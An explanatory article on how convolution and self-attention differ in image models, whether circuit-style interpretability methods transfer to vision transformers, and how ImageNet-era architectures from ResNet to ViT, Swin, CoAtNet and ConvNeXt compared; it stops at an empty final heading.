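# Attention in image models, and whether interpretability methods carry over to it

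## What convolution, attention and circuit analysis are

Image recognition means getting a computer to identify what a picture contains. The programs that do it best are neural networks. A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying and adding. The multipliers, called weights, are learned from example images rather than set by a programmer. A large network has tens of millions of weights or more, and nobody who trains one knows in advance what each weight will do. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain how a trained network reaches its answer by studying its weights and the intermediate values they produce.

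The first detailed work of this kind dealt with convolutional networks (convnets), which dominated image recognition until about 2020. Most leading image models now use self-attention, which comes from language models, with or without convolution. Interpretability researchers have one set of tools for convnets and another for language models, and an attention-based image model resembles both kinds of model but doesn't quite match either. How far the tools carry over depends a good deal on how convolution and self-attention differ.

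### Convolution

A convnet holds an image as a stack of grids, or channels. At the input there are three, for red, green and blue. Each later layer computes new channels from the old ones, and each number in a channel is the activation of a neuron at one position in the image. To compute it, the layer takes a small window of the previous layer, often 3×3 or 5×5 positions, multiplies every value in the window by a weight and adds up the products:

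y_b(p) = f( Σ_a Σ_δ W_ba(δ) · x_a(p + δ) )

Here a runs over the input channels, b is the output channel, p is the position, δ is an offset inside the window, and f is a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The weight W does not depend on p, so the layer uses the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. A detector for vertical edges therefore works as well in the top left corner as in the bottom right, and with a 5×5 window the layer needs only 25 weights for each pair of input and output channels.

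Each window is small, but stacking layers widens the area a neuron can respond to. A neuron in the first 3×3 layer covers 3 pixels across, a neuron in the next covers 5, and after L layers the field of view is 1 + 2L pixels wide. A neuron at the centre of an image 224 pixels wide would therefore need 112 layers beneath it to take in the full width. Practical convnets need fewer layers because they shrink the grids along the way. Still, as *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) points out, a single convolutional layer whose window is narrower than its input cannot connect every pair of positions, and doing so takes a stack of layers. Early neurons in a convnet can therefore respond only to local patterns, and anything that depends on a whole object has to be detected in later layers.

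### Self-attention and the vision transformer

Vaswani and colleagues built the transformer, a network for machine translation that uses no convolution. It reads a sequence of vectors, or tokens; in text, a token stands for a word or a piece of one. In self-attention the network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of one token's query with the keys of all tokens, which gives a score for each, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The output for that token is the average of all the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is:

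Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. If a query's scaled scores against three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax towards giving one token nearly all the weight, which makes the training signals almost vanish. Dividing by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in each query or key vector, counteracts this.

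The formula does not include distance, so a single layer can connect any two positions. Attention also computes its averaging weights from each input, whereas a convolution applies the same weights to every image.

*An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied a standard transformer directly to images. Its vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and treats each as a token. The common configuration, ViT-B/16, is the "Base" size with patches of 16×16 pixels, so a 224×224 image gives (224 × 224) / (16 × 16) = 196 patches. Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned matrix converts into a patch token, a vector that in this model also happens to have 768 entries. The network adds a learned position embedding to each token, because attention would otherwise have no information about where a patch came from. It also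 puts a class token (CLS) at the front, bringing the total to 197 tokens. The class token belongs to no patch, and the model computes its output from that token's final state.

Each token can attend to every token, itself included, so one attention operation produces 197 × 197 = 38,809 weights. ViT-B/16 runs twelve such operations, called attention heads, in parallel in each of its twelve layers. For a single photograph, the 144 heads produce about 5.6 million attention weights. The trained model computes these weights anew for each image and stores only the matrices that generate them.

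Each layer also has an MLP block after its heads, a small two-layer network with 3,072 neurons that processes every token separately, so only attention moves information between patches. As a counterpart to a convnet's field of view, Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the average distance over which each head gathers information. Some heads in the lowest layers already reached across most of the image, while others gathered information only from nearby patches. The average distance grows with depth in a ViT, but depth doesn't set a rough upper limit on how much of the image a neuron can respond to, as it does in a convnet.

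### The residual stream

Each transformer layer adds its output to its input. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study from the AI company Anthropic, calls the running total the residual stream. For each token, the stream starts as the token's embedding. Every attention head and MLP block reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back in, so the final state is the sum of the embedding and every component's output. Direct logit attribution calculates how much each term in that sum contributed to the score for "tabby cat". Residual networks (ResNets), a widely used family of convnets, also add each block's output to its input, but they apply non-linear functions to the stream itself, so their final state is not a simple sum of the blocks' outputs.

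Elhage and colleagues observed that, because the residual stream is linear, one could rotate it, and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. The stream's individual entries therefore have no special meaning, and there is little reason to look at "entry 412" on its own. In an MLP block, a non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages meaningful properties to line up with single neurons. Methods that inspect neurons one by one therefore suit the MLP blocks but not the stream.

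The stream also has far fewer dimensions than the network has neurons. ViT-B/16 has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 MLP neurons, which all read from and write to the same 768-dimensional stream.

### Features, circuits and InceptionV1

The circuits programme began with a convnet. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI, described what they had learned from going neuron by neuron through InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014. They presented their findings as three claims, which they called speculative.

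- Features are the basic units of a neural network. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or a floppy ear, and it corresponds to a direction in the activations of a layer, often simply to one neuron.
- The weights connect features into circuits. A circuit is a small part of the network's computation, some features together with the weights between them, that accounts for a given behaviour.
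- Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. This is the universality claim.

The method follows from the first two. An analyst first works out what neurons in adjacent layers respond to, using the photographs that activate each one most and feature visualization, which adjusts an image step by step until it strongly activates the chosen neuron. The analyst then reads the weights between the neurons. Where the layer has a 5×5 window, the connection from one neuron to the next is a 5×5 grid of positive and negative numbers, which can be printed and inspected. A positive weight at the bottom means that the earlier feature excites the later neuron when it appears at the bottom of the window. One neuron in the middle of InceptionV1 detects cars. It is excited by wheels in the lower part of its window and by car windows in the upper part. Olah and colleagues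 also followed two mirrored pathways across several layers, one for dog heads that face left and one for heads that face right. The pathways inhibit each other and then join in neurons that respond to either. The project's most fully worked case is a family of curve detectors.

These pictures are slightly simplified. Many InceptionV1 layers first reduce the number of channels and then apply the larger window, and the grids multiply the two steps together, leaving out the ReLU between them. The readings can still be proved wrong, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit a weight.

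Some neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and feature visualization showed whiskers, fur and shiny bonnets, with nothing common to all three. Olah and colleagues call such a neuron polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. They explain polysemantic neurons by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. InceptionV1 has a car detector in one layer, but the next layer has no pure car neuron and spreads the car feature over neurons that respond mostly to dogs. Later layers can still tell dogs and cars apart as long as the two rarely appear together. A network can store many features this way because a space of n dimensions has only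 n directions at right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Sparse autoencoders are a later attempt to separate the mixed features. They are small networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

Olah and colleagues described their evidence for universality as anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet. These are all convnets, so the finding left open whether the same features form in a network without built-in local windows.

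### Reading weights when the route depends on the image

The car-detector exercise can't be repeated in the same way on a ViT's MLP neurons, because they have no grid of weights over neighboring positions. Suppose one of these neurons responds to cars, and we want to know whether wheels below excite it. The neuron's input comes only from its own token's residual stream, so information about a wheel in another patch has to arrive through an attention head. How much arrives depends on the attention weight between the two patches. The head computes that weight from each image, so there is no fixed weight for a wheel two patches down.

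Elhage and colleagues met the same obstacle in language models. They concluded that the circuits approach needed substantial rethinking there, since attention heads are "quite different from anything in conv nets". Their answer was to split each head in two. Written with x_j for the residual stream at token j, the output of a head at token i is

h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j, where A = softmax of the scores x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

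If we leave out the scaling factor and some normalisation, the query and key matrices occur only as the product W_Qᵀ W_K, the query-key part, which determines where the head takes information from. The value matrix and the head's output matrix occur only as W_O W_V, the output-value part, which determines what the head copies from there and in what form it writes it. Both products are fixed after training, so they can be inspected directly. The attention pattern A varies with the input, but one can run the model, save all its attention patterns, and run it again with those patterns frozen. In a transformer with only attention layers, and leaving normalisation aside, the output is then a linear function of the input tokens.

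The split worked well for toy language models. In a one-layer model, the expanded matrices show directly which earlier word a head attends to and which next word it makes more likely. By one summary measure, 10 of the 12 heads were mainly copying. The matrices also explained errors. A head that raises the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also raise that of "keep in bay", because separate matrices determine which word it attends to and how that word affects the output. In two-layer models, heads in the second layer built on the output of heads in the first, so the analysis had to follow combinations of heads.

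It was less clear how much of this would help with images. The toy models had no MLP blocks, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues reported limited success in finding MLP neurons they could interpret. Their readings also relied on a vocabulary. Each input to a language model is one of about 50,000 known tokens, so each row and column of an expanded matrix corresponds to a token. A ViT's outputs correspond to named classes, but its inputs are patches of pixels, which don't come from a fixed vocabulary.

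Attention can also act like convolution. Elhage and colleagues showed that any convolution can be written as a sum of attention heads that each attend to one fixed offset, so nine such heads reproduce a 3×3 window. They cited work by Cordonnier and others which found that vision models often have many heads of this sort. An analyst could in principle use those heads to reconstruct the grid of weights. For the other heads, the weights into a neuron are indexed by the head that carried the information, not by the direction it came from. A neuron in the first MLP block of ViT-B/16 has thirteen connections to any given input feature, one direct and one through each of twelve heads. That is fewer than the 25 in a 5×5 window, but interpreting any of the twelve spatially requires knowing what the head attends to, which may be "the patch above" or "other patches of the same animal".

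### Testing a circuit by activation patching

Researchers intervene on activations to test a hypothesis they formed by reading weights, or to find a circuit without reading weights. The crudest intervention is ablation, which sets an activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. Researchers then record what the model no longer does correctly. Activation patching, which is more selective, replaces an activation with the value the same component had on a different input. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating "activation patching" as a synonym of "interchange intervention", another term used in the literature.

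*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence while replacing the activations of one component, such as an MLP block, with the saved ones. If the output moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. The experimenter repeats this for every component. Components that deal only with grammar, language or subject matter show no effect because the two sentences share these, so the choice of sentences determines what the experiment can detect.

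The direction of copying also matters. Copying activations from a normal run into a corrupted one shows which components are enough to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a normal run shows which components the behaviour needs. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why the two results can disagree. If the behaviour needs both component A and component B, restoring either one alone does nothing, but corrupting either one disrupts it. If either component is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one does no damage. This second case occurs in some language models, where backup heads take over when a main head fails and make the main head look less important than it is.

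Finding components one at a time is exploratory. To confirm a circuit, the experimenter corrupts everything outside it at once and measures how much of the behaviour remains, which is called faithfulness.

Activation patching requires only that a model have activations to overwrite, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, records its use beyond language models. Suitable input pairs are harder to make with images than with text. Swapping one word leaves the rest of a sentence in place, but swapping a cat for a dog in a photograph usually changes the outline, shadows and background, and can move an ear to a different patch. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that even on text, different corruption methods and success metrics could lead to disparate conclusions about which components matter. Patching results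 on vision transformers are therefore hard to compare unless the image pairs and metric are reported with them.

### Which techniques carry over

Interpretability researchers have asked which methods used on InceptionV1 and language transformers also work on ResNets, vision transformers (ViTs), and ConvNeXt, a newer convnet that borrows design ideas from ViTs. For a ViT, the obvious first tests are to display the attention patterns of heads in the early layers, run feature visualization on the MLP neurons, and apply direct logit attribution near the output.

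People disagree about whether this work is worth doing. Those mainly concerned with the safety of very capable AI have reason to doubt it, because they expect such systems to be built around language models, which most of the field now studies. On that view, an extra hour of effort does more good on text, other things being equal. The arguments for the work are more about reverse engineering in general than about images. Research on InceptionV1 persuaded many people that reverse engineering a network was possible, but few followed it up. If AI developers move to a new architecture, somebody will need to know how much of the existing work still applies, and the move from convnets to vision transformers is a past example to study. That move is also a fair test of universality. Images themselves matter too, because many large models now take them as input alongside text.

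Researchers disagree more sharply about whether vision needs its own methods. Some say it is crucial to extend interpretability work to images. The sceptical view is that mechanistic interpretability has yet to accomplish anything useful in any domain that simpler methods could not, so extending it now seems premature. On this view, researchers should check that images pose no additional obstacle, but it is hard to see why a method that solved the problem for language would fail on vision.

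Defenders of image work respond with three arguments. First, attention works differently in the two kinds of model. In a GPT-style language model it runs only backwards, from each word to earlier ones, whereas in a ViT every patch can draw on every other. Second, language is already divided into words, so analysts can usually name the features they find in a language model, which may make these models look better understood than they are. Much of what an image model represents has no name. This is most true of models such as DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without labels or captions, and least true of classifiers, whose categories people chose. Third, image models are more convenient to study. They tend to be far smaller than language models of comparable ability, and for some image tasks, such as removing noise from a picture, the correct output is known exactly.

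The point about names seems the strongest of these, though it is more about what counts as an explanation than whether a given technique runs. Experiments can settle the point about mechanism, and even the sceptics agree that someone should test it.

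## How image recognition came to use attention

Image recognition moved from convolution to attention between 2017 and 2021, and researchers measured most of the progress on the ImageNet benchmark. ImageNet has 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes. Top-1 accuracy is the share of validation photographs for which a model's first guess is right. AlexNet, a convolutional network (convnet), won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and convnets, usually ResNets, led the field for almost a decade. ResNet-50, which has 50 layers and about 25.6 million parameters (learned numbers), became the model that researchers tried to improve. With its original training, its top-1 accuracy is about 76%. The best models have since passed 90%, so the early scores are useful only for comparing designs.

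### Attention added to convnets

Researchers first looked for cheap ways to let a convolutional layer use information from outside its window. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, did this for whole channels. Their block takes the channels u_1 to u_C that a convolution has produced and averages each one over all H × W positions, which leaves a single number per channel:

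z_c = (1 / HW) Σ_i Σ_j u_c(i, j)

A small two-layer network then turns these C numbers into one factor per channel:

s = σ( W_2 · ReLU(W_1 z) )

The sigmoid σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the block multiplies every value in channel c by s_c. If an image contains a lot of fur, the block could leave the channels for animal parts almost unchanged and weaken those for car parts.

Adding squeeze-and-excitation blocks to ResNet-50 lowered its top-1 error from 24.80% to 23.29%. The blocks increased computation per image by 0.26% and the number of parameters by about 10%. Hu and colleagues also won the 2017 ImageNet competition with networks of this type. They describe the block as self-attention on channels, but it multiplies every position in a channel by the same factor, so it doesn't move information from one particular place to another. The weights between two neurons in such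 a network still form a fixed grid, which is multiplied by a factor that varies with the image.

Wang, Girshick and colleagues (2017), in *Non-local Neural Networks*, let distant positions exchange information directly. They started from non-local means, an older method of removing noise from a photograph, which averages pixels that have similar surroundings even if they lie far apart. Their version computes for each position i

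y_i = (1 / C(x)) Σ_j f(x_i, x_j) g(x_j)

where j runs over all positions, f measures how closely two positions are related, g is a linear map and C(x) normalises the sum. If f is the exponential of a dot product between linear maps of x_i and x_j, this is self-attention. The block multiplies y_i by a matrix W_z and adds the result to its input. When W_z starts at zero the block changes nothing at first, so one can insert it into a trained convnet and continue training.

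Wang and colleagues worked mostly on video. On Kinetics, a set of clips that show 400 kinds of human action, their ResNet-50 baseline scored 71.8%, and adding five non-local blocks raised this to 73.8%. ResNet-101, a much deeper network, scored 73.1% without the blocks, so extra depth doesn't explain the gain. When they varied f, a single block scored 72.7% with the self-attention version and 72.9% with a plain dot product that has no softmax. They concluded that access to distant positions produced the improvement and that the softmax weighting was not essential. On still images, one block improved object detection by about one point with less than 5% more computation, and further blocks in the main network brought diminishing returns.

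Both of these methods kept all the convolutions. Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Augmented Convolutional Networks*, replaced some of them. In their layer, convolution computes one part of the output channels, self-attention computes the rest, and the layer joins the two sets. They also had to give attention some information about position. They did it by adding two learned terms to the score, one for the horizontal and one for the vertical distance between positions i and j:

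score(i, j) = q_i · (k_j + r^W(j_x − i_x) + r^H(j_y − i_y)) / √d

Here q_i is the query at i, k_j is the key at j, and d is the number of entries in each. The added terms depend only on the offset between the two positions, so if the picture shifts, the layer's output shifts with it, as in a convolution.

Attention needs a score for every pair of positions. A 56×56 grid has 3,136 positions and therefore about 9.8 million pairs per head. For this reason, Bello and colleagues used attention only in the last three stages of ResNet-50, where the grid is 28×28 or smaller, and varied the share of channels that attention computed.

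| Share of channels from attention | Parameters | ImageNet top-1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (ResNet-50) | 25.6M | 76.4% |
| 25% | 24.3M | 77.7% |
| 50% | 22.3M | 77.3% |
| 75% | 20.7M | 76.7% |
| 100% | 19.4M | 73.9% |

A mixture of convolution and attention worked best. Factors other than attention explain part of the drop in the last row. That network has about a quarter fewer parameters than ResNet-50, and Bello and colleagues suspected that their method of shrinking the grid also reduced its accuracy somewhat. Without the position terms, the network would have lost another 2.8 points.

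Results from this period depend a lot on the surrounding system. Hu and colleagues reported that squeeze-and-excitation blocks raised the detection score of Faster R-CNN, an object detector built on ResNet-50, from 38.0 to 40.4. When Bello and colleagues added the same blocks to another detector, RetinaNet, its score fell from 36.8 to 36.5, while their own layers raised it to 38.2. They suggested that the blocks lose spatial detail that a detector needs because they average over all positions. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why Faster R-CNN improved.

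### Attention in place of convolution

A few months later, several of the same researchers removed spatial convolution from most of the network. In *Stand-Alone Self-Attention in Vision Models*, Ramachandran, Parmar and colleagues (2019) replaced the 3×3 convolution in each block of a ResNet with self-attention over a small neighbourhood and kept the rest of the structure (*A Survey of Visual Transformers*, 2021). Restricting attention to a neighbourhood avoids comparing all pairs of positions. On ImageNet, the new network beat its convolutional baseline with 12% fewer arithmetic operations and 29% fewer parameters. In object detection, the researchers matched RetinaNet with 39% fewer operations.

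They also found that attention helped most in the later layers, and the survey reports that keeping convolution in the first layers improved the network further. Zhao and others got a similar result with a different form of local attention. *Transformers in Vision* (2021), a second survey, reports that their networks beat ResNet baselines on ImageNet with considerably fewer parameters.

However, careful training can improve the baseline without adding attention. *Scaling Local Self-Attention for Parameter Efficient Visual Backbones* (2021) introduced HaloNet, another ResNet with local attention instead of spatial convolution. For a fair comparison, the researchers first tuned their ordinary ResNet-50 and got 77.6%, where the literature commonly reports about 76.3%. This 1.3-point gain required no change of architecture and was as large as the one Bello and colleagues got by adding attention.

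Doing less arithmetic also didn't always make the networks faster. Chips for neural networks run large, regular matrix multiplications efficiently, but local attention breaks the work into irregular pieces. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested a ResNet that attends along rows and columns. It was reasonably accurate for the amount of arithmetic it did, but it ran extremely slowly on TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks.

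### DETR, a transformer on top of a convnet

In May 2020 Nicolas Carion and colleagues at Facebook AI published DETR, short for "detection transformer". An object detector draws a box around each object and names it. Detectors at the time usually proposed many overlapping boxes, scored them, and then removed duplicates with a hand-written rule. DETR used neither the proposals nor the rule.

DETR starts with an ordinary ResNet, which reduces the image to a grid 32 times smaller in each direction. An image of 800 × 1,056 pixels becomes 25 × 33 = 825 positions, and DETR treats each as a token. A transformer encoder lets these tokens exchange information by self-attention. A transformer decoder then starts from 100 learned vectors called object queries. Each query attends to the image tokens and to the other queries, then outputs either a class and a box or "no object". During training, an algorithm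 pairs each real object with exactly one query. If two queries find the same dog, the algorithm pairs only one of them with it, so the queries learn to avoid duplicates by attending to each other.

DETR performed about as well as a well-tuned Faster R-CNN. It was better at detecting large objects and worse at small ones, and it took much longer to train. The convnet still did all the early visual processing, and the transformer compared and combined the resulting features.

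### The vision transformer

Dosovitskiy and colleagues removed the convnet as well. They changed the language transformer as little as possible so that they could use existing, fast implementations almost unaltered. Their main change for images was to cut them into patches. Cordonnier and others had already applied full self-attention to patches of 2×2 pixels, but patches that small are practical only for small images, and the group had not trained at large scale.

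The ViT came in three sizes. Base has 12 layers and 86 million parameters, Large has 24 layers and 307 million, and Huge has 32 layers and 632 million. ViT-H/14 is the Huge model with patches of 14×14 pixels. Dosovitskiy and colleagues first trained each model on a large dataset (pre-training), then trained it briefly on the target dataset (fine-tuning), usually with larger images. At 384×384 pixels, a model with 16-pixel patches has 576 patches instead of 196, so they interpolated the old position embeddings to fit the larger grid. They built the image's two-dimensional layout into the model only in this step and when cutting the image into patches.

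They also built a hybrid in which a ResNet first computes a grid of features and the transformer takes each grid position as a token. It resembles the encoder half of DETR but classifies the whole image.

#### Dependence on pre-training data

Three datasets served for pre-training. ImageNet has 1.3 million images, and ImageNet-21k, a larger public collection with 21,000 classes, has 14 million. JFT-300M has 303 million and belongs to Google, so outside researchers could not repeat the largest experiments. After fine-tuning on ImageNet at 384×384 pixels, the models reached these accuracies:

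| Pre-training data | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.3M images | 77.91% | 76.53% | not reported |
| ImageNet-21k, 14M images | 83.97% | 85.15% | 85.13% |
| JFT-300M, 303M images | 84.15% | 87.12% | 88.04% |

When pretrained on ImageNet alone, the Large model did worse than the Base model, and both did worse than comparable ResNets. Pretraining on JFT-300M instead raised the Large model's accuracy by more than ten points, but for the Base model it was hardly better than pretraining on ImageNet-21k.

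The datasets differ in their classes and images as well as their size, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained models on random subsets of JFT-300M, with the same settings throughout. ViT-B/32 did much worse than a ResNet-50 that used similar compute when both were trained on 9 million images, but better when they were trained on 90 million or more. The same was true of ViT-L/16 and a larger ResNet.

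#### Accuracy and compute against the best convnets

Two convnets held the records at the time. BiT-L was a very wide ResNet with 152 layers, pre-trained on JFT-300M. Noisy Student was a large EfficientNet, a convnet family designed partly by automated search. It was trained on ImageNet and on JFT images without their labels. The table gives the pre-training compute in TPUv3-core-days, the number of processor cores multiplied by the days they ran. These ViT scores are slightly higher than those above because the fine-tuning used larger images and averaged the weights over training steps.

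| Model | ImageNet top-1 | TPUv3-core-days |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14 | 88.55% | 2,500 |
| ViT-L/16 | 87.76% | 680 |
| BiT-L (convnet) | 87.54% | 9,900 |
| Noisy Student (convnet) | 88.4–88.5% | 12,300 |

The best ViT was barely more accurate than the best convnet, but pre-training it took about a fifth as much computation. Dosovitskiy and colleagues cautioned that the training schedule and other settings also affect the amount of computation needed, so they ran a more controlled comparison of ResNets, ViTs and hybrids, all pre-trained on JFT-300M. ViTs matched the ResNets' average accuracy over five datasets with between a quarter and half of the computation. For example, one ViT-L/16 reached 87.12% on ImageNet with 1,567 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), while the largest ResNet needed 3,306 to reach 87.22%.

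Hybrids did better than pure ViTs when computation was scarce. A ResNet-50 with a ViT-B/32 on top scored 84.90% using 106 exaFLOPs, whereas ViT-B/16 used 224 and scored 84.15%. The advantage disappeared among the larger models. A hybrid with ViT-L/16 and the pure ViT-L/16 both scored 87.12%, and the hybrid used slightly more computation. This surprised Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who had thought that convolutional processing of local detail might help at any size.

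### Why built-in structure matters less with more data

An architecture's inductive bias is the way it makes some solutions easy to learn and others hard or impossible. A convnet has a strong inductive bias because of its small windows and shared weights. Even if few training photographs show a cat in the bottom left corner, a convnet that has learned to detect cat ears elsewhere will detect them there too. A ViT also applies the same matrices to every patch, but only after adding a different position embedding to each one. It has to learn from examples that an ear looks the same whichever embedding comes with it, and which patches are neighbours.

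The trained position embeddings show that the model does learn how the patches are laid out. Patches that lie close together have similar embeddings, and so do patches in the same row or column. In a quick test with five labelled images per class, ViT-B/16 scored 64.2% with its standard embeddings and 61.4% with none. It scored 64.0% with embeddings that represent rows and columns explicitly, so supplying the layout by hand did not improve the score.

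A flexible network can fit 1.3 million photographs in many ways, many of which rely on coincidences that don't hold for new photographs. For example, most of the snowmobiles in the training set might happen to be on the right. Convolution makes such solutions hard to learn, and so does a larger dataset, because fewer coincidences hold across 300 million images than across one million. With enough data, a network can mostly avoid these solutions without convolution's built-in restriction, which also prevents some useful computations, such as comparing two opposite corners in the first layer.

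The attention patterns fit this explanation. The short-range heads in a ViT's lowest layers work much like an early convolution. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that this local attention is less pronounced in hybrids, where a ResNet has already done the local processing. The plain ViT seems to use part of its capacity to learn a substitute for convolution.

If this account is right, anything that rules out coincidences should help a ViT, even without more photographs. Data augmentation should do this, because it randomly crops, flips, distorts and blends the training images so that the network rarely gets exactly the same picture twice.

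### DeiT and the training recipe

In December 2020 Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Facebook AI published DeiT, the "data-efficient image transformer". Its basic version has the same architecture as ViT-B/16. They trained it on ImageNet alone, with heavy augmentation and stronger regularisation (techniques that make a network less likely to memorise its training set). One such technique, stochastic depth, skips randomly chosen blocks during training.

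*CoAtNet* (2021) lists DeiT-B at 83.1% with images of 384×384 pixels. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had reported 77.91% for ViT-B/16 with the same training images and final resolution. The five-point difference comes from the training recipe and is nearly as large as the Base model's gain from 303 million extra images. Another version of DeiT, which also learned to imitate the answers of a trained convnet, scored higher still, possibly because it picked up some of the convnet's inductive bias.

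But the recipe didn't work for deeper networks. In *Going deeper with Image Transformers*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021) extended the small version of DeiT, which scores 79.9% with 12 layers, to 36 layers. Training broke down before the end, at 78.9%. Skipping blocks more often during training raised the deep network's score to 81.9%. They then added LayerScale, which multiplies each channel of a block's output by a learned factor that starts close to zero, so each block contributes almost nothing at first and gains influence gradually. This raised the score to 82.9%. After training, one can absorb the factors into the neighbouring weight matrices without changing what the network computes, so LayerScale helps only by making training easier.

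Touvron and colleagues also changed how the model summarises an image for classification. In a standard ViT, the class token goes through every layer with the patches, so the same weights have to both process the patches and summarise them for the classifier. Their model, CaiT, adds the class token only for the last few layers, typically two, where it gathers information from patch tokens that no longer change. The best CaiT trained only on ImageNet scored 86.5%, matching the best result of any network trained that way. Less than a year earlier, the best ViT trained only on ImageNet had scored under 78%.

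### Swin, CoAtNet and the return of local structure

Other researchers put some of the convnet's structure back. Swin, which Ze Liu and colleagues at Microsoft Research published in March 2021, uses small patches of 4×4 pixels and limits attention to windows of 7×7 patches. A 224×224 image has 56 × 56 = 3,136 patches. Full attention would need about 9.8 million weights per head, while the 64 windows need 49 × 49 weights each, or about 154,000 in total. In every second layer, Swin shifts the windows by half their width so that information can pass between them. At three points it merges each group of four neighbouring patches into one token, so the grid shrinks towards the output as it does in a convnet. The original ViT has only a coarse grid. Swin's fine early grid is useful for detection and for segmentation, which assigns a label to every pixel.

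Hybrid models kept convolutions and combined them with attention. *On the Integration of Self-Attention and Convolution* (2021) divides the research of these years into models built from attention and models that treat attention and convolution as complementary. Google's CoAtNet, in the second group, uses convolution in its early stages and attention in its later ones, which is consistent with Ramachandran and colleagues' finding that attention helps most in late layers.

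When trained only on ImageNet, CoAtNet beat the ViT variants and roughly matched the best convnets. CoAtNet-3 scored 85.8% with 168 million parameters, while NFNet-F3, a convnet, scored 85.7% with 255 million and slightly more computation. After pre-training on JFT-300M, CoAtNet-4 nearly matched the 89.2% of a larger NFNet in half the training time. The largest CoAtNet, pre-trained on Google's even larger JFT-3B dataset, reached 90.88%, a record at the time. Hybrids did better here than in the ViT paper, where their advantage disappeared in large models. But the designs differ, since Dosovitskiy and colleagues had put a standard ViT on top of a ResNet, while CoAtNet's designers chose the convolutional and attention stages to work together.

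### Convnets with modern training

By this time vision transformers had better training recipes and more modern components than the ResNets they were usually compared with. Zhuang Liu and colleagues at Facebook AI and Berkeley built ConvNeXt to give a convnet the same advantages. They began by training an unchanged ResNet-50 with a recipe close to those of DeiT and Swin, which raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. They then changed the architecture one step at a time, cutting the image into 4×4 patches at the start, widening the convolution windows to 7×7, applying each spatial convolution to a single channel, and using fewer activation functions and normalisation layers. The resulting network, which contains no attention, scored 82.0%, against 81.3% for the Swin model of similar size.

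*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), the paper that introduced ConvNeXt, reports that after pre-training on ImageNet-21k, ConvNeXt performed as well as or better than Swin models of similar size and ran slightly faster. Many researchers had expected such a convnet to fall behind once both models had more data. ImageNet-21k is much smaller than the datasets Google used, so the result left open what would happen at the largest scale.

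Smith, Brock and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023). They pre-trained NFNets, a family of convnets from about the same time as the ViT, on JFT-4B, a dataset of roughly 4 billion labelled images. They left the architecture unchanged and tuned only simple settings such as the learning rate. For the vision transformers, they used published accuracies and estimated the training compute by running the original code on TPU-v4 chips.

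| Model | Type | Pre-training data | TPU-v4 core-hours | ImageNet top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | convnet | JFT-4B | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | transformer | JFT-3B | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | transformer | JFT-3B | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | transformer | JFT-3B | 280,000 | 90.45% |

With one more augmentation technique during fine-tuning, the NFNet reached 90.4%. As computation increased, its error on held-out JFT images fell along a straight line on a log-log plot, the same kind of trend that language transformers follow. Smith and colleagues concluded that there is no strong evidence that pre-trained ViTs have an advantage in a fair comparison, and that many papers had used weak convnets, typically the original ResNet, as their baseline.

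The comparison isn't perfectly even. The pre-training datasets differ somewhat, the NFNets were tuned for the chip on which compute use was measured, and the accuracies all come from one benchmark, on which the best models now score very close together. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with a large general advantage for attention. The ViT paper found a two- to fourfold reduction in computation compared with ResNets, and a better convnet seems to remove most of that advantage.

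### How much of the gain came from attention

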